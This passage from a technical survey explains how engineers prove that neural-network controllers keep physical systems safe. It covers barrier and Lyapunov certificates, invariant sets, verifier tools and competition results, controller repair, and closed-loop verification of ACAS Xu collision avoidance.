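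h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x), with 0 < γ < 1

for every state x in the safe set. The value may fall towards zero but never below it, so the plant stays in the set. In continuous time the rate of change of h must be at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If the condition holds for a particular controller, the set is invariant under that controller. If it holds for at least one allowed command in each state, h is a *control* barrier function and the set is controlled invariant.

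For the cart, h = 3.2g − v² works. Let a be the cart's total acceleration, command plus slope. As long as the cart is still moving after one second, h has changed by

−(a + 1.6)(v + v⁺)

Neither speed is negative, so h falls only if a is above −1.6. Full braking gives at most −1.6 on any permitted slope, so h never falls under full braking. This short calculation covers every gap and speed, but someone has to find h first.

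A *Lyapunov function* proves that the plant stays within a set, as a barrier does, and also that it returns to a resting point. The function is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory. The states where it is below a chosen level form an invariant set, provided they all lie inside the region where these conditions hold. A Lyapunov function suits a satellite that has to hold its direction, whereas a car in traffic has no fixed resting point and needs only a barrier.

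### Sum-of-squares programming

Sum-of-squares programming searches for such functions automatically, provided the plant and the function are polynomials. It relies on the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. The polynomial x² − 2xy + 2y², for example, equals (x − y)² + y², so it is never negative. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) uses this to turn the barrier condition into a convex optimization problem, which standard solvers can handle.

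The condition often needs to hold only in part of the state space, such as where a polynomial q(x) is at least zero. To prove that p(x) is non-negative there, the solver looks for another sum of squares s(x) such that p(x) − s(x)q(x) is also a sum of squares. Then p(x) is at least s(x)q(x), which is non-negative in that region. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) builds on a general version of this technique.

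Apart from numerical error in the solver, a solution is a proof for every state in the region. If the solver finds none, a polynomial of higher degree might still exist. The computation grows more slowly with the number of state variables than it does for a grid. A polynomial of degree six gives a matrix with 20 rows for 3 state variables, 84 for 6 and 680 for 14. The number of rows also rises quickly with the degree. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) leaves plants with more state variables to future work, and proposes a restricted form of the method for them that needs less computation.

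A neural controller isn't a polynomial, but some networks fit the format. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, describe a ReLU neuron, which outputs its input z if z is positive and zero otherwise, exactly by

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0, y(y − z) = 0

where y is the output. Some smooth neurons, such as those based on the tanh function, allow only an approximate description, which makes a proof harder to find. Each neuron also adds a variable, and the method describes two successive runs of the network. A network like the one in the cruise-control study, with three inputs, 30 neurons and one output, would give 68 variables. A certificate of degree four in all of them would need a matrix with 2,415 rows unless the solver exploited some special structure.

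### Certificates from a learner and a checker

The certificate can itself be a neural network, which removes the restriction to polynomials. A learner trains the network on sampled states until the barrier or Lyapunov conditions hold at every sample. A checker, which may be a neural network verifier, then searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its data and retrains the network. The loop ends when the checker proves that no such state exists.

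In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train a controller and a Lyapunov function together in this way. Their checker handles sines and tanh neurons, but only within a bounded region. It also works poorly near the resting point, where the quantities it compares all approach zero. They therefore exclude a small ball around that point from the check and prove stability inside it using a linear approximation of the plant.

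*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) applies both approaches to plants with random disturbances. The sum-of-squares method cannot handle one of the two-state examples because it contains a sine, but the learner and checker found neural barriers for it. In one set of runs, one version of the barrier condition produced no certificate with either of two network sizes, while two other versions succeeded within about three minutes. Because success depends on such details of the formulation, a failed search is weak evidence of a problem with the plant or its controller.

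### Plants that are partly a neural network

Some physical effects, such as turbulence, are hard to write as equations, and engineers may train a network to predict them. The network is then part of the plant model. Ye and colleagues add such a network to ordinary equations:

x⁺ = f₀(x, u) + f_NN(x, u)

Their algorithm applies the backward recursion to boxes of states. For each box, it looks for a single command that moves the whole box into the current set. To test a command, it computes a second box guaranteed to contain all the next states and checks whether that box lies inside the set. If no command works, it splits the original box in half and tries again, discarding pieces that still fail at a chosen minimum width. There are infinitely many commands, but the result can change only when a face of the second box crosses an edge of the set. These crossings divide the commands into finitely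 many regions, so the algorithm needs to test only one command per region.

The remaining set is controlled invariant for the model, whatever minimum box width is chosen. A companion algorithm marks states that certainly lie outside the maximal controlled invariant set. The states between the remaining set and the marked states are undecided, and in the examples this band narrows as the boxes shrink.

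Both examples have two states. For lane keeping, the computation took less than 4 seconds even with boxes about 1.5 millimetres wide. For a vehicle moving through turbulent flow, it took 80 seconds with 1,024 divisions per axis and 34 minutes with 4,096. Li, Wei and colleagues had earlier used boxes for plants modelled entirely by a ReLU network, in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025). The number of their smallest boxes is the product of the number of divisions along each axis, so it grows exponentially with the number of states, as with a grid.

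Ye and colleagues' algorithm does not allow for disturbances, which they leave to future work, so its result applies only to a plant that follows the model exactly.

### Why a safe controller can fail the check

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 4 m/s². It needs

10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres

to stop, so a state with exactly that gap lies on the edge of the maximal controlled invariant set. Only full braking keeps the car in the set from there. A network that brakes at 3.8 m/s² needs 13.2 metres and fails the check. It may nevertheless be safe in service, if the car always has that much room when it starts to brake.

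One remedy is to use a smaller set. If the engineers compute the set as though the car could brake at only 3.6 m/s², the edge at 10 m/s moves out to 13.9 metres. The network brakes harder than this set requires, so it passes, although the proof covers fewer starting states.

A smaller set can also reject a controller that the larger one would accept. A network might hold 10 m/s until the gap is 13 metres and then brake at the full 4 m/s², stopping the car half a metre short of the obstacle. The car never leaves the maximal set, but it crosses the 13.9-metre edge of the smaller set without braking, so the controller fails. The set therefore has to suit the controller's behaviour, and shrinking it further does not always help.

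### The maximal set and the controller's own set

The maximal controlled invariant set depends on the plant and its limits, not on the controller, so the same set can be used for any number of controllers. A counterexample from this set is a state where a safe command existed but the network did not output it. Engineers can use such states to retrain the network. The maximal set also suits a safety filter, a run-time component that replaces a learned controller's command when that command would take the plant out of the safe set.

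An invariant set of the controller itself identifies states from which that particular finished network is safe. Any such set within the allowed states lies inside the maximal one. The controller's own set is the better choice for an assessor who receives a controller from a supplier and cannot change it.

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, developed a method for that situation. It uses α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier that requires its region of inputs to be a box. A learned controller's invariant sets are rarely box-shaped, so the method changes the coordinates in which it describes the states:

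1. The engineers fix a box in a new coordinate system.
2. They train an invertible neural network, which converts states to the new coordinates and back, until every sampled state in the box appears to stay inside it.
3. The verifier tries to prove that every state in the box moves to a state in the box. If it succeeds, converting the box back gives a curved invariant set in the original coordinates.

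The method found a proven set for each of 45 learned controllers, which steered a two-state pendulum, a four-state cart balancing a pole, and a six-state aircraft moving in a vertical plane. The comparison method, which normally adjusts the controller and a Lyapunov function together, found no set when the controller was fixed.

The aircraft sets are tiny, however. Their volume is between 0.016 and 0.025 percent of the size experts had specified as desirable. They extend quite far along most axes but fill only about 0.3 percent of the smallest box that encloses them, whereas an ellipsoid would fill 8 percent. To establish that a state is safe, an operator therefore has to convert the whole state with the invertible network and check whether the result lies in the box that defines the safe set. Checking each speed and angle against its own range isn't enough.

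The models in this study contain no disturbance, and the proof covers only the sampling instants. Song and colleagues explain that an engineer must add a bound on the motion between samples and confirm that the enlarged set contains no unsafe state.

A proof about a controlled invariant set does not apply to a network that learned from the set. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, show this for a car that must reach a target within a fixed number of steps. They compute a chain of sets along a planned path and prove that, from every state in one set, some command moves the car into the next despite the disturbance. They then train a network to follow the chain, but its guarantee is only statistical, based on test runs.

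### When the equations are unknown

All these methods require a model. If nobody knows the plant's equations, engineers have to estimate them from measurements and then account for the error.

Hu and colleagues assume that the rate of change of the state is a combination of known functions with unknown weights:

dx/dt = A Z(x, u)

Z is a list of candidate terms, such as speeds, squares and sines, and A is a table of numbers. The engineers record states, commands and rates of change at a series of times and solve for A. They need at least as many measurements as terms, taken under sufficiently varied conditions. Exact data give an exact model. With bounded measurement errors, many tables fit the data, and Hu and colleagues require the Lyapunov conditions to hold for all of them.

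The list may contain unnecessary terms, but it must include every necessary one. If the real plant has dry friction and the list does not, the proof can succeed for a model that does not match the plant. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* addresses systems whose sensors do not measure every state. It uses Bayesian inference, which produces a range of models weighted by probability instead of a single model.

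A network trained as a plant model needs the same caution, because its error is usually reported as an average. In the lane-keeping example of Ye and colleagues, the mean squared error on test data corresponds to a typical error of about 0.7 millimetres, roughly half the width of the smallest boxes. The largest error could be many times greater, and the average does not bound it. If the verification method accepts disturbances, engineers can treat the model error as an additional disturbance and choose a bound that covers the largest error they have reason to expect. The final proof then depends on that bound being correct.

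### Signs that something is wrong

An empty set is the clearest sign that something is wrong. The disturbance may be stronger than the actuators, or a modelling mistake, such as letting a lead car accelerate without limit, may have made every state unsafe. The resolution may also be too coarse. The algorithm of Ye and colleagues returns an empty set whenever it finds no invariant set at the chosen resolution, and it may find one with smaller boxes.

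An empty set is also dangerous if it goes unnoticed. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* notes that the empty set is trivially invariant. Every controller passes a containment check on an empty set, because there are no states to check. Before running the check, engineers should confirm that the set contains specific states in which the machine will operate.

A safe set can also be non-empty but too small for the machine to do its work. Comparing the set's volume with that of the operating domain gives a first indication, although the aircraft example shows that ranges along single axes can mislead. A better test is to record states from ordinary operation and count how many lie inside the set. If few do, the proof may be correct but cover very little of what the machine normally does.

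A proof that holds only for a narrow disturbance bound is another warning. Suppose the steepest slope under the cart adds 0.5 m/s² instead of 0.4. From 5 metres and 4 m/s, full braking slows the cart to 2.5 m/s by the time the gap is 1.75 metres. The old set allows at most 2.37 m/s at that gap, so even the best possible controller fails. The engineers have to compute a new set for the wider bound and check the network again. In the new set, the cart needs 5.33 metres at 4 m/s. Repeating this for several bounds shows how large the disturbance can get before the proof fails.

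## Checking the network against the safe set

Once engineers have a safe set, they can use a neural network verifier to run the containment check. Most verifiers accept only networks as input, so engineers must first encode the plant model and the safe set as extra layers.

### Adding the plant to the network

A network layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds constants and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A linear plant model has the same form without the nonlinear function, so engineers can append x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ed to the controller as one more layer. A *skip connection* carries the state x past the controller to this plant layer. A final layer computes Px⁺ − q, which gives one number for each inequality in Px⁺ ≤ q, and the check succeeds if none of these numbers can be positive.

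For cruise control, substituting the next speed and gap into the 0.8-second headway limit gives

v + 0.18a − h − 0.2v_T − 0.02a_T ≤ 0

The worst disturbance is a_T = −2, which turns the last term into +0.04. For the car from the earlier example, at 20 m/s and 16.4 metres behind a lead car at 18 m/s, this leaves 0.18a + 0.04 ≤ 0, so the network must brake at a rate of at least slightly more than 0.22 m/s². The verifier has to prove such a statement for every state in the set and for each of the set's inequalities.

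The query also has to include the limits of the actuators. If the car clips every command to the range from −4 to 2 m/s², two extra neurons reproduce the clipping exactly:

−4 + ReLU(a + 4) − ReLU(a − 2)

Many verifiers accept only a box of inputs, but the safe set is usually a polytope, Px ≤ q. Engineers can enclose the polytope in a box, carry the state x through to the network's output, and define a counterexample as a state inside the polytope whose successor is outside it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark that does this with a skip connection, because the competition's file format could not relate inputs to outputs directly. In cersyve, another benchmark from the competition, each file merges a plant, a controller and a learned safety certificate into one network. The verifier must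 prove over the whole state space that the certified set contains no forbidden state and that the closed loop never leaves the set. The nine control tasks have between two and six state variables.

A nonlinear plant adds sines, products or other functions to the query, and some verifiers can bound these directly. Engineers can also replace the plant's equations with a ReLU network trained to imitate them, as one VNN-COMP benchmark does for a quadrotor moving in a plane. This makes the query easier, but the proof then applies to the trained network, so the engineers still have to bound its error relative to the original equations.

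### Two cases for each neuron

A ReLU neuron with input z and output y is in one of two cases: either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Once a program has fixed the case for every neuron, the query becomes a list of linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve quickly. But each added neuron doubles the number of combinations, and verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

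Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, delays choosing between the cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs:

1. It treats z and y as separate variables and finds values that satisfy all the linear inequalities.
2. It looks for a neuron whose values break the rule y = ReLU(z) and adjusts one of them.
3. If the same neuron keeps breaking the rule, it splits the problem into the neuron's two cases and continues with each.

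Values that satisfy every rule form a counterexample, and the property holds if every branch is impossible. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex and the verifier used in the driving study, also tightens the range of each neuron's input, which often rules out one of the two cases before any split.

Other tools represent each choice by a variable that is either 0 or 1 and pass the problem to a commercial optimizer. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares two such tools, OVERTVerify and OvertPoly, which approximate nonlinear functions of one variable in the same way but encode the resulting problem differently. These encodings are precise, but they require piecewise-linear neurons such as ReLU and don't scale to large networks.

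### Propagating bounds through the layers

A cheaper approach computes the range of each layer's outputs from the range of its inputs. Consider a plant with one state, a controller with two neurons and the safe set [−1, 1]:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

x⁺ = x + 0.5u

When x is between −1 and 1, each ReLU term is between 0 and 1, so u is between −1 and 1. If the verifier treats x and u as independent, it computes a range of [−1.5, 1.5] for x⁺. That range extends beyond the safe set, so this calculation does not prove that x⁺ stays inside it.

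The controller is nevertheless safe. It computes u = −x, so each step halves the state, and the true range of x⁺ is [−0.5, 0.5]. The state could reach 1.5 only if x = 1 and u = 1 at the same time, but the controller outputs u = −1 when x = 1.

Splitting the states at zero recovers enough of this connection for a proof:

- For x in [0, 1], the command is in [−1, 0], so x⁺ is in [−0.5, 1].
- For x in [−1, 0], the command is in [0, 1], so x⁺ is in [−1, 0.5].

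Both ranges lie inside the safe set, and together the two cases cover every starting state.

*Linear bound propagation* can prove the same result without splitting, because it keeps track of how each value depends on x. It encloses every neuron between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines into the example gives

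x⁺ ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25

With α = 0, the right-hand side is at most 1 and the matching lower bound is −1, which is just enough for a proof. With α = 1, the bounds are 0.5 and −0.5, the exact range. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so a program can safely search for the α that gives the tightest one.

The verifier α,β-CROWN performs this search for all uncertain neurons together, on a graphics processor. Often, most neurons have inputs that keep the same sign throughout the region, so they are exactly linear there and add no error. In a 500-neuron controller examined by Akinwande and colleagues, only seven neurons had inputs that could change sign during the first pass of the analysis.

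### Splitting where the bounds are too loose

On larger networks and regions, the gaps between the lines add up, and even the best lines may not give a proof. α,β-CROWN then uses *branch and bound*, splitting the problem into parts and computing new bounds for each. It drops the parts it has proved, splits the undecided ones again and stops if it finds a counterexample.

The program can split either an input's range or a neuron. Halving the range of one input tightens the bounds everywhere, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs, so this is practical for a controller with three inputs but not for one that reads thousands of pixels. Splitting a neuron, by fixing it to one of its two cases, works regardless of the number of inputs.

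A neuron split adds a condition, such as z ≥ 0, that ordinary bound propagation cannot use because it bounds each neuron separately. α,β-CROWN adds a multiple β of the condition to the bound. The bound is valid for every β ≥ 0, so the program can optimize β along with α. It chooses which neuron to split by making a shortlist from rough estimates, computing the actual bounds for each candidate and picking the one that improves the bounds most.

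### One step or many

The containment check avoids the errors that build up in multi-step reachability, where each computed set of states becomes the next starting set. In the two-neuron example, treating x and u as independent multiplies the width of the interval by 1.5 at every step. After ten steps, the computed interval is about 58 times its original width, although the true interval has shrunk to about a thousandth of that width.

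Boxes cause a similar problem when the states rotate. Suppose the plant rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the tool starts each step from the previous step's box, the box after ten steps is 32 times as wide as the original square.

Multi-step analysis is still necessary when the machine has to reach a goal, such as a docking port, because an invariant set does not show that the machine ever arrives. It also helps when nobody has found a usable safe set, or when a controller briefly leaves its safe set S and then returns. If every trajectory from S is back in S after k steps and avoids all accident states in between, the controller is safe indefinitely, even though it fails the one-step check. The query for this k-step check contains k copies of the network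 and the plant.

Reachability analysis can also find an invariant set by itself. If every state the loop could reach in the next step already lies within the current computed set, the loop can never leave that set, so a bounded computation is enough to prove safety for all future time.

CLIPPER, a tool from Akinwande and colleagues, combines two ways of analysing many steps. By default, it puts a new box around the states after each step, which is fast but discards the connections between variables. If a box is too large to prove the property, CLIPPER bounds the state at that step by linear functions of the initial state and all the disturbances so far, which retains connections that the boxes lose. CLIPPER can also split the states at an intermediate step instead of only at the start. On two test systems, this produced final sets with 1.4 to 1.7 times less volume than the same number of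 splits made only at the start.

### What verifiers can solve now

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on networks alone, or on systems already merged into a network. In 2025 it had 25 benchmarks, 16 of them in the main track. Each tool ran on cloud computers of equal cost, with at most six hours per benchmark. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150, because a wrong proof is much worse than no answer.

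| Tool | Benchmarks entered | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 16 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 1,370 | 1,055 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 1,072 | 1,018 | 2 |
| CORA | 14 | 908 | 946 | 20 |
| nnenum | 11 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| NNV | 15 | 728 | 354 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 740 | 317 | 437 |

These are the main-track counts when the judges allowed counterexamples a rounding error of one millionth. The penalty matters because of tools like SobolBox, which samples the network's outputs, searches nearby for extremes, and reports the property as proved if it finds no violation. The judges counted 437 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

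The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard they are to verify. The largest network classifies images, and some of its queries involve changing only one pixel. The cersyve networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but the tools have to cover their whole state space. The ACAS Xu networks, another regular benchmark, have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters each.

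The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for closed loops with neural controllers. Its 2025 suite contained 12 problems based on nine systems. In each, the task is to determine whether the loop reaches a goal, avoids unsafe states or does both. Akinwande and colleagues converted the competition's continuous-time models to discrete steps and reran several tools on one desktop computer, so their times are not official competition results.

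Four of the 12 specifications turned out to be false, and for those a tool could only compute the reachable set. The table gives times in seconds for the eight that hold, with a dash where a tool found no proof.

| System | States | Steps | Hidden neurons | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 × 20 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| Cart with rotating actuator | 4 | 20 | 3 × 100 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
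| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 1 × 500 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 × 64 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 3 × 64 | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 2 × 256 | – | – | – |

Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems and CORA eight, but these totals include the false specifications. CLIPPER proved six specifications and CORA five. CLIPPER was much faster than the older tools that encode everything with 0-or-1 variables. On the unicycle, it took 79 seconds, while OvertPoly took more than an hour and OVERTVerify four and a half hours. CORA was faster than CLIPPER there, probably because it does not enclose the rotating states in upright boxes.

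No tool in the comparison proved a property of a system with more than six states. The plant seems to be a bigger obstacle than the network at this scale. CLIPPER can split both states and neurons, and it picks the split with the larger expected improvement. It never split a neuron on these problems.

The conversion to discrete steps also limits what the proofs mean, because it assumes that the rates of change stay constant during each step. The cart problem uses a step of one time unit, which makes the undriven cart's oscillation grow by 41 percent per step in the discrete model, while its size stays constant in the original equations. We can therefore conclude little about the continuous cart from a proof for the discrete one.

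Controllers that read images remain much harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues studied an emergency-braking system in which one network generates the camera image and a second brakes. An earlier study had divided the system's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided, partly because it could not analyse more than three steps at once. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. A short calculation was enough for 1,105 of them, because the car loses some speed to drag at every step and so stops in time even if the network never brakes, and analysing the network settled only the other 11.

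### Exact checks, region by region

Treating each ReLU neuron as two cases also gives an exact way to check the network. The boundaries where neurons switch divide the inputs into regions with flat faces, and within each region the network is a single linear function. A program can list the regions and check them one at a time. Two cases for each of 300 neurons make about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but most of them never occur. The tool in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) listed all 39,835 regions of an ACAS Xu network in 8 seconds.

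Hyperlyve uses the regions to check Lyapunov functions, the energy-like functions that prove stability. The ReLU network here is the Lyapunov function V, which the tool trains and then verifies. Within one region, V(x) = g·x + b, with a fixed vector g. Two checks are then enough:

- V is positive throughout the region if it is positive at every corner, apart from a corner at the resting point, where V must be zero.
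- V falls along every trajectory in the region if g·f(x) is negative there, where f(x) is the plant's rate of change.

Only f remains nonlinear in the second check, so the tool has much less to approximate than a verifier that must bound V and f together. The tool splits the region further where its bounds on f are too loose.

The hardest system with a neural controller was a two-joint robot arm with four states. The controller had four hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons. Training and verifying a Lyapunov function for it took 53 minutes. Hyperlyve checked the finished function in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the first- and second-placed tools in VNN-COMP 2026, timed out after an hour. Hyperlyve also handled an epidemic model with ten states in 77 seconds, but that system has no controller.

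Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the checking problem is co-NP-complete, so the running time can still become very long on other networks. The tool does not check a box around the resting point that extends one millionth in each direction, though its competitors leave a far larger gap. For the arm, the result covers only joint angles and speeds within about 0.39 of the resting point, so a safety proof needs a level set of V that fits inside this region.

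### The verified network and the deployed one

A verifier reads a file describing the network, while the machine runs compiled code on its own processor. The proof applies to the machine only if the compiled code computes nearly the same commands as the network described in the file.

Rounding is one reason the same network can give different results on different computers. In VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples violated the property on the tool's computer but not on the judges'. Kaulen and colleagues had not seen this in earlier years, and they published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of a millionth. Similarly, a property proved with no margin can fail on another computer. PyRAT accounts for rounding in its own calculations, but this does not cover cases where the machine running the network performs the operations in a different order, which is the weakness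 Szász and colleagues exploited.

File conversion and signal processing can cause larger errors. Akinwande and colleagues had to convert the ARCH-COMP network files to run immrax on them, and they checked that the outputs agreed to within 0.0001. Several of the controllers rescale or shift the network's output. The cart's controller, for example, subtracts 10 from it, so a query that leaves out the subtraction is about a different controller.

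Quantisation replaces the network's numbers with coarser ones, often 8-bit integers, so that it runs on cheap hardware. If engineers can show that the deployed command never differs from the verified one by more than ε, they can treat the difference as part of the disturbance. In the cruise-control inequality, an error of ε in the acceleration shifts the left side by at most 0.18ε. Rounding only the output to 8 bits, over the range from −4 to 2 m/s², causes an error of up to 0.012 m/s² and a shift of up to about 2 millimetres. Rounding the weights can change the command much more. Comparing the original and quantised networks on test data does not bound that change, but engineers can use a verifier to bound the largest difference between their outputs when both receive the same input.

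Verifying the quantised network itself is simpler. The controllers in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) are digital circuits from the start. Each divides the states into a finite number of cells and issues one fixed command per cell, with no floating-point multiplication, so the analysis can use the exact commands the circuit will issue. For ordinary networks, the surrounding code needs its own check, as in the three-step driving procedure.

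A bug in the verifier could undermine its results, so some researchers are developing verifiers that output a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### After a counterexample

Engineers should first replay a counterexample with the deployed code and the plant model, and check that the starting state lies in the safe set, the disturbance is within its bounds and the next state is outside the safe set. If the violation disappears, the cause may be rounding or a difference between the verified and deployed versions of the network. If it remains, the engineers still have to rule out a fault in the specification or the simulator, like those Prebet and colleagues found in the highway study.

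When a counterexample is genuine, engineers have to change the controller. Blocking the command that led to the unsafe state may not be enough, because the mistake may have come many steps earlier. If a car is already going too fast to stop in time, for example, no command will keep it safe. From every state in a controlled invariant set, at least one command keeps the system in the set, so engineers can correct each failing state without checking earlier steps.

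ReachECO, a repair tool by Kresse and colleagues, computes the reachable states step by step. When it finds a violation, it searches for a different command that avoids the violation, going back one step at a time if it finds none. It then looks for a single controller that satisfies all the corrections. In a cruise-control test, repair and verification took 163 seconds on average when the tool was given only the collision states, and 3 seconds when it was also given every state from which a collision was unavoidable.

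Retraining is the usual alternative, but it changes the controller everywhere and can introduce new failures. Kresse and colleagues compared the two approaches on a larger version of the cruise-control test, in which the lead car drives at constant speed. All the methods in the table had access to the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable.

| Method | Controller | Time (seconds) | Commands changed | Safety proved |
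|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Circuit | 2 | 8% | Yes |
| Retraining on counterexamples | Circuit | 25 | 97% | Yes |
| Retraining on counterexamples | ReLU network | 1,760 | 48% | Yes |
| Local patch (REASSURE) | ReLU network | 88 | 1% | No |

The patched ReLU network changed least, partly because it was safer to begin with. The verifier could not handle the structure that the patch created, so the network has no proof and its 88 seconds cover only the repair. Before patching a network, engineers should check that their verifier will accept the result.

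ReachECO's success does not carry over directly to ordinary networks, because it relies on a finite number of cells with one command each. Its tests also involved few states. Retraining is still the more general option for a ReLU network, and it works better with many counterexamples from different parts of the safe set than with one. When Yarbrough and colleagues tested an early, faulty Lyapunov function for a three-state system, all three tools found a first counterexample in about two seconds. Hyperlyve continued through the remaining regions and had found 221 counterexamples after 12 seconds, all of which could be used in the next round of training.

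The last counterexamples are the hardest to find. α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes to find a violation in a nearly correct Lyapunov function for the robot arm, and Vibecheck found none within the hour. Engineers who stop the verifier early during retraining may therefore mistake a controller with a few remaining faults for a safe one. After the final change, they have to rerun the full check on the whole safe set, because correcting the known counterexamples doesn't show that the controller is safe in the other states.

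A repair may also address a violation that does not exist. In another of Kresse and colleagues' tests, a navigating car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis could not rule out a violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the command in 39 cells and obtained a proof in 42 seconds. The original controller may have had a rare fault, or the computed sets may have been too large. In either case, the repair made a proof possible, but some of the commands it changed may already have been safe.

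## Aircraft collision avoidance

Avoiding another aircraft is the aerospace task that most resembles following a car. In both tasks, the controller uses a few state variables to decide, at regular intervals, how to stay clear of one other vehicle. The ACAS Xu networks have become a standard test case for neural network verifiers, so more evidence exists for collision avoidance controllers than for most other aircraft controllers.

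### Tables and networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing. ACAS Xu has five advisories, including two weak turns at 1.5 degrees per second and two strong turns at 3 degrees per second. The advisory depends on the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the *intruder*), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

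To build the lookup tables, the designers divided these quantities into a grid and scored every advisory at every grid point by its later consequences, weighing the risk of a near mid-air collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. In flight, the system looks up the scores and issues the best advisory. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) report that these tables take up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics. The proposed replacement is a set of 45 small neural networks totalling about 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time to loss of vertical separation (nine ranges), so each needs only five inputs and only one runs at a time.

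Aviation adopted the table-based version. The standards group RTCA SC-147 developed the ACAS Xu controller around tables, and NASA flew demonstrations of it on its Ikhana aircraft. ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, also uses a table and had become an international standard by 2019, according to Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, wrote that the FAA was exploring the neural networks, and two years later Clavière and colleagues still described them as an alternative design without a proof of safety. A collision caused by the networks is therefore not evidence against the table-based system.

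### Proofs about one network

The earliest proofs, including the one about an intruder directly ahead, covered only the networks. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to cover the inputs more systematically. They took about 2.66 million inputs with known correct advisories and grouped neighbouring inputs that shared an advisory. They then used the verifier Reluplex to try to prove that a network gives the same advisory throughout the region within each group's radius. They proved this for 125 regions, and for another 52 they could rule out only particular wrong advisories. They also found inputs for which the network advised a strong right turn when the correct advisory was "clear of conflict".

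Like other open-loop proofs, these do not show that the aircraft stay apart, and they do not cover inputs that fall between the regions. Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed using the regions as contracts in a proof about the whole system, with a run-time guard for all other inputs. They worked through this approach only for an illustrative example, a car that must stop at a red light.

### Following encounters forwards

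Julian and Kochenderfer analysed the closed loop. Because some of the ACAS X systems were not public, they built two similar ones, VerticalCAS, which issues advisories to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS, which issues advisories to turn. They computed tables for both and trained networks to imitate them. The networks' advisories matched those from the tables 94.9 and 97.9 percent of the time, so a proof about the tables would not have covered the networks.

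Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the states into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could issue anywhere inside it.
3. Start with the cells in which an encounter can begin. Compute where each possible advisory could take the aircraft within a second, and mark every cell that this region touches.
4. Repeat the third step from the marked cells until one of them contains a collision or the set of marked cells stops changing.

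If the set stops changing without a collision, it is an invariant set of the closed loop, and the proof holds for unlimited time.

Verifying VerticalCAS took 653,600 cells and 5.5 CPU-hours of network analysis. The method proved the system safe against an intruder in level flight, even if the pilot's vertical acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², but the proof failed at 6 ft/s². Verifying HorizontalCAS took 74 million cells and 227 CPU-hours. The method proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but only with the aircraft's own speed fixed at 200 feet per second, the intruder's at 185, and the intruder flying straight. Because the cells include states the aircraft can't reach, a failed proof does not mean that a collision is possible.

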